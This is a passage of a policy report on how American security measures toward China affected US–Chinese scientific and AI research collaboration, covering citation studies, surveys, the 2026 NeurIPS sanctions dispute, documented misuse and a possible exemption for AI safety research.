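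The two groups followed similar trends before the investigations, and the gap between them opened in 2019, before the pandemic. It was wider in fields that depended heavily on NIH money and Chinese partners. The investigations are therefore a likely cause, though the pandemic may have added to the later losses because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries. The 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed described lost grants, fewer Chinese students and a reluctance to start new projects with China. Abandoned projects would have produced papers years later, so the long-run loss could be larger.

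The 10 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for AI, because life scientists depend on the NIH far more than computer scientists do, and AI researchers get much more of their money and computing power from companies.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) covers all of science and engineering and compares the years before and after 2016, when American politicians became more hostile to China. It uses CVs that academics posted online to follow 129,223 people who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019. After 2016 ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who graduated in America became 4 per cent less likely to stay. Many students chose other English-speaking countries instead. In publication data, the output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8 to 11 per cent.

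Many of these changes began before the NIH investigations and the China Initiative. They also affected people with Chinese surnames and Western given names, who were probably American-born, and people with no professional ties to China. Flynn and colleagues conclude that scientists were reacting more to perceived hostility than to any particular rule. If so, ending a programme such as the China Initiative would not bring all of them back. The study is limited because an algorithm guessed ethnicity from names and many academics do not post a CV. Chinese universities were also improving quickly, and a comparison group can only partly correct for that.

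They found that scientists in China cited American research less after 2016, which makes the NIH study harder to interpret. American scientists with Chinese co-authors probably had more readers in China to lose, so part of the 10 per cent fall in citations may reflect a smaller Chinese audience rather than weaker research. Losing readers would not explain the small fall in the number of papers.

Surveys help explain why scientists withdrew. Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022). Most felt a chilling effect from possible investigations, although an overwhelming majority wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Some considered avoiding federal grants, especially in engineering and computer science, and some considered leaving the country. People with strong feelings about the investigations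 were probably more likely to respond, and those who considered leaving did not necessarily leave.

In an earlier survey of 1,949 researchers at top American universities, 16 per cent of those who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early. Of these, 61 per cent did so to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative. That is roughly one in ten of the researchers with recent work involving China.

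### Chinese scientists with American partners

*Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) examines the Chinese side of the same partnerships. It compares researchers in China who had often worked with Americans but never with Europeans to those who had done the reverse. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by 6 per cent and its papers in top journals by about 9 per cent, relative to the second group. Its total number of papers fell only slightly. Researchers in the first group found new co-authors, but these were less accomplished on average.

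When a Chinese researcher lost the American coauthor on a four-author paper, the estimated loss in top journals was roughly one whole paper, as if the American had been essential to the work. That is about four times the quarter of a paper one might expect if the four authors contributed equally. The strongest Chinese researchers lost the most.

Aghion and colleagues also roughly estimated that, without the fall in joint work after 2018, Chinese researchers as a whole would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. Their total output was only about 4 per cent lower than it would have been. This estimate counts the whole fall in joint papers as an effect of American policy, including any part that the pandemic caused. A similar study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect on Chinese researchers.

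Flynn and colleagues found little or no loss of output in China, but they studied researchers who had cited American work. Both results could be right, because a scientist in Hangzhou who loses a co-author in Michigan can still read American papers.

The loss per affected scientist was about the same size in the United States and China, and China's growth in top-journal papers continued. Both findings weaken the argument an American official might make that damage to Chinese science is a success. Neither study measured whether the lost papers would have had any military use.

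### Joint papers and moves in AI

Counts of joint AI papers are less consistent than these studies. Feng's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* reports that Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, counted about 9,660 American-Chinese papers in 2021, down from more than 10,000 a year earlier. The next edition showed growth of 2.1 per cent over the same year, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). Databases often add papers late, so the first figure for a new year is unreliable.

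Longer data series agree more on the direction of change. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney told The Wire China that joint AI work by the United States and China peaked in 2019 (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026). In a study of 1.4 million AI papers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a split into two camps from 2022 to 2025. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* links a fall in the international share of machine learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between the two countries.

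Part of the apparent separation is a result of China's growth. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, a 2025 analysis by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, measures how intensively two countries work together as

I = C ÷ √(R₁ × R₂)

where C is the volume of joint work and R₁ and R₂ are the two countries' total research output. Suppose two countries each publish 1,000 papers and share 100, so that I is 0.10. If one of them then publishes 4,000 and they still share 100, I falls to 0.05, although no one has ended a collaboration. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that American-Chinese collaboration in AI was already below the expected level, and falling further behind it, between 2000 and 2021. Security measures cannot explain the early part of that trend.

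Growth does not explain all of the decline, because the unadjusted volume has also fallen since 2019. In 2016 nearly half of China's international collaborations involved Americans, and by 2025 ASPI put the share at slightly more than a quarter. These figures cover 74 technologies, not AI alone. China was still America's leading partner in AI research in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025).

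The lost papers may have been better than average. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, a study of more than 350,000 AI scientists, found that the two countries' joint work has more impact than the work each does without the other. Collaboration may not explain all of the difference, because strong researchers may also find it easier to attract partners abroad.

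The number of AI specialists moving to the United States also fell by 89 per cent between 2017 and 2025, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Arrivals still exceeded departures, but the rolling average of net arrivals fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The data leave out AI specialists in China, so they show little about the effect of measures against China. Canada and Germany lost more specialists than they gained in 2025, which also suggests wider causes.

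Evidence on Chinese recruits is mostly anecdotal. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Simon (2026) warns in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that a more closed America would have to pay to replace the graduate and postdoctoral workers who came when it was more open, and sees little sign that it is doing so.

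### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, briefly excluded Chinese companies listed in a sanctions database. China had overtaken the United States in papers presented there the year before. On 23 March the California-based foundation that runs the conference published a handbook for authors that barred submissions from institutions under American sanctions and linked to a government search tool for identifying them. The tool listed dozens of Chinese organisations, including Huawei and the facial recognition company Megvii.

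The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, stopped funding members' trips to the NeurIPS conference, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The association also said that its funding programmes would no longer count NeurIPS papers as research output. Some Chinese scientists refused to help with peer review.

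Four days after publishing the handbook, the organisers reversed the policy. In a notice on the NeurIPS website, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), they blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers and said the tool covered far more restrictions than the law required them to follow. They had meant to exclude only those on a narrower list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

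Early reports named the wrong list. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) cited the Treasury's list of "Specially Designated Nationals", with whom Americans may do almost no business. But Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii were in the Treasury's database under a lighter restriction, the older ban on buying the publicly traded securities of certain Chinese companies. For four days, the conference used that securities list to decide whose papers it would review.

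The Chinese federation continued its boycott after the apology. One Chinese scientist who helped run earlier NeurIPS reviews told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" at home. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, and the effect on Chinese participation is not yet clear.

Submissions to another conference give reason to doubt that official disapproval will keep many Chinese authors away. The China Computer Federation downgraded the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in its ranking, which Chinese universities use in promotions. Researchers in China still sent more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting in Bremen, over 60 per cent of the total, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Fewer attended than had registered, largely because German consular officials in Guangzhou refused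 many visas. Defying an open boycott is politically riskier for an author than submitting to a downgraded conference, so Chinese participation in NeurIPS may hold up less well.

### Documented misuse, and how common it is

Some collaborations have helped Chinese security agencies. In one case that did not involve AI, police researchers in China compared the DNA of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with samples that a Yale geneticist had shared, as part of work on telling ethnic groups apart. In 2018, staff at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing wrote AI papers with researchers from the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military runs. There is no public evidence that the military used the results.

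Investment offers clearer examples of support for surveillance than co-authorship does. GGV, a Californian venture capital firm, invested in Megvii, which the Commerce Department put on its Entity List in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. An investor in such a company shares in the profits of its surveillance work and may help it grow, whereas a co-author usually contributes to one published result.

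The scale of academic contact with military institutions is better documented than its consequences. In 2018 ASPI reported on joint research by Australian universities and the Chinese military, and estimated that the military had sent more than 2,500 scientists to study abroad since 2007, some of whom hid their affiliation. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) identified about 1,400 papers published over two years that involved Chinese partners and acknowledged American defence funding. More than half involved institutions tied to China's defence research and industry. Those ties are a reason for concern, especially when the Pentagon funds the work, but the committee's count does not measure military use of the research.

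Known cases are rare compared with collaboration overall. American and Chinese researchers co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). In 2018, 99,000 American researchers in all fields had Chinese co-authors. The China Initiative produced 77 cases, fewer than one for every thousand of these researchers, and not all of the defendants were academics. Many charges concerned disclosure rather than spying. In the editorial *The China Initiative must end* (2022), Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, saw very little evidence that the campaign had uncovered actual transfers of trade secrets.

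These ratios probably understate misuse. An army does not announce which papers it found useful, and prosecutors can charge only what they discover and what the law forbids. A single transfer could also do more harm than thousands of ordinary papers do good. Suppose that a fraction p of collaborations causes a harm H, the others each bring a benefit B, and a restriction stops all of them alike. The restriction is worthwhile only if

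H ÷ B > (1 − p) ÷ p

If one collaboration in a thousand is harmful, discouraging all of them is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 999 times the usual benefit of a harmless one. If a funder restricts only work with military universities, where perhaps one project in twenty is harmful, the harm needs to be only more than 19 times the benefit. These fractions are invented, but they illustrate why rules aimed at particular partners and subjects are easier to defend than pressure on everyone with Chinese colleagues.

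### Whether safety research could be exempt

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. The United States and China would both benefit from some of its results, which is the usual argument for exempting it from security restrictions. *Finding Safe Zones for Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more generally for identifying subjects on which the two countries can still work together. It gives the example of scientists who cooperated across the Iron Curtain and later helped their governments through difficult negotiations. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* recommends protecting specific sensitive work while keeping channels open where the public benefit is evident.

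Much safety research needs no special exemption, because export controls already exclude research that its authors intend to publish. But some safety findings are dangerous to publish. Suppose the Michigan professor and a colleague in Hangzhou discover a reliable way to make a model give instructions for a cyberattack. If they responsibly keep the method secret, they can no longer rely on that exclusion, and the professor may need a licence to share any controlled details.

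Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared safety topics by risk in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They asked whether joint work would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival in particular, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. They considered shared protocols and methods of verifying claims about AI systems to be among the more suitable topics.

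Safety projects that look alike can differ in what they reveal and how their results can be used. A joint paper on how many test questions a safety evaluation needs reveals little about any model. A joint test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may require dangerous questions and answers, and the results show which safeguards fail. Research on making image recognition harder to fool can prevent car accidents, but it can also help a drone see through camouflage. Methods for making a model follow human instructions more reliably often make it more useful for every purpose, including military ones. An exemption for anything called "safety" would therefore be too broad, and officials would have to define the exemption by subject and by what the partners exchange.

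A safety exemption from the outbound rule would cover very little. A foundation that gives money to a safety laboratory in Shanghai receives no shares, so its grant is not an investment under the rule. The rule might cover an American who buys shares in a Chinese company that sells safety tests, especially under the October proposal. The Treasury could allow such a deal under its national interest exemption, without a separate category for safety.

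Politics and funders' rules are larger obstacles. The renewed science agreement leaves out AI, so government agencies cannot use it for joint safety projects. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* suggests that cooperation start with research on how to govern AI, but notes that American policy now treats advanced AI as an export to promote rather than a shared risk. At the United Nations in September 2025, a senior White House official rejected "global governance" of AI.

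### Which costs belong to investment screening

The order of events rules out the outbound programme as a cause of most of the measured losses.

| Cost | First seen | Likely causes | Role of investment rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer Chinese doctoral students in America | 2016 | Perceived hostility, visa policy, better Chinese universities | Probably none |
| Fewer citations for scientists with partners in the other country | 2019 | NIH investigations, China Initiative, possibly the pandemic | Probably none |
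| Fewer joint papers in critical technologies | After 2019 | The same pressures, research security rules and export controls | None from the outbound rule before the 2023 order; unmeasured since |
| Chinese boycott of NeurIPS | March 2026 | The organisers' mistake and the Chinese response | Indirect, through the older ban on buying securities |
| Abandoned joint ventures and shareholdings | 2025 at the earliest | Outbound rule | Direct, but nobody has counted them |

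Inbound screening directly affected at least one university when the British government blocked Manchester's licence to a Beijing company. Screening can also stop foreign buyers or investors from acquiring or funding a university spin-out, though studies of co-authorship would not detect this.

Outbound screening could make universities cautious about collaborations it does not cover. A university lawyer who is unsure what counts as a joint venture may advise against a shared laboratory that the rule allows, or even discourage ordinary co-authorship. The surveys suggest that scientists react to perceived risk in this way, but those scientists were responding to investigations that could end a career. A duty to report an investment is much less frightening, so it probably deters less collaboration.

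The October proposal would increase the direct effect on research collaboration by banning the Michigan university's joint company for robot vision, which the university now only has to report.
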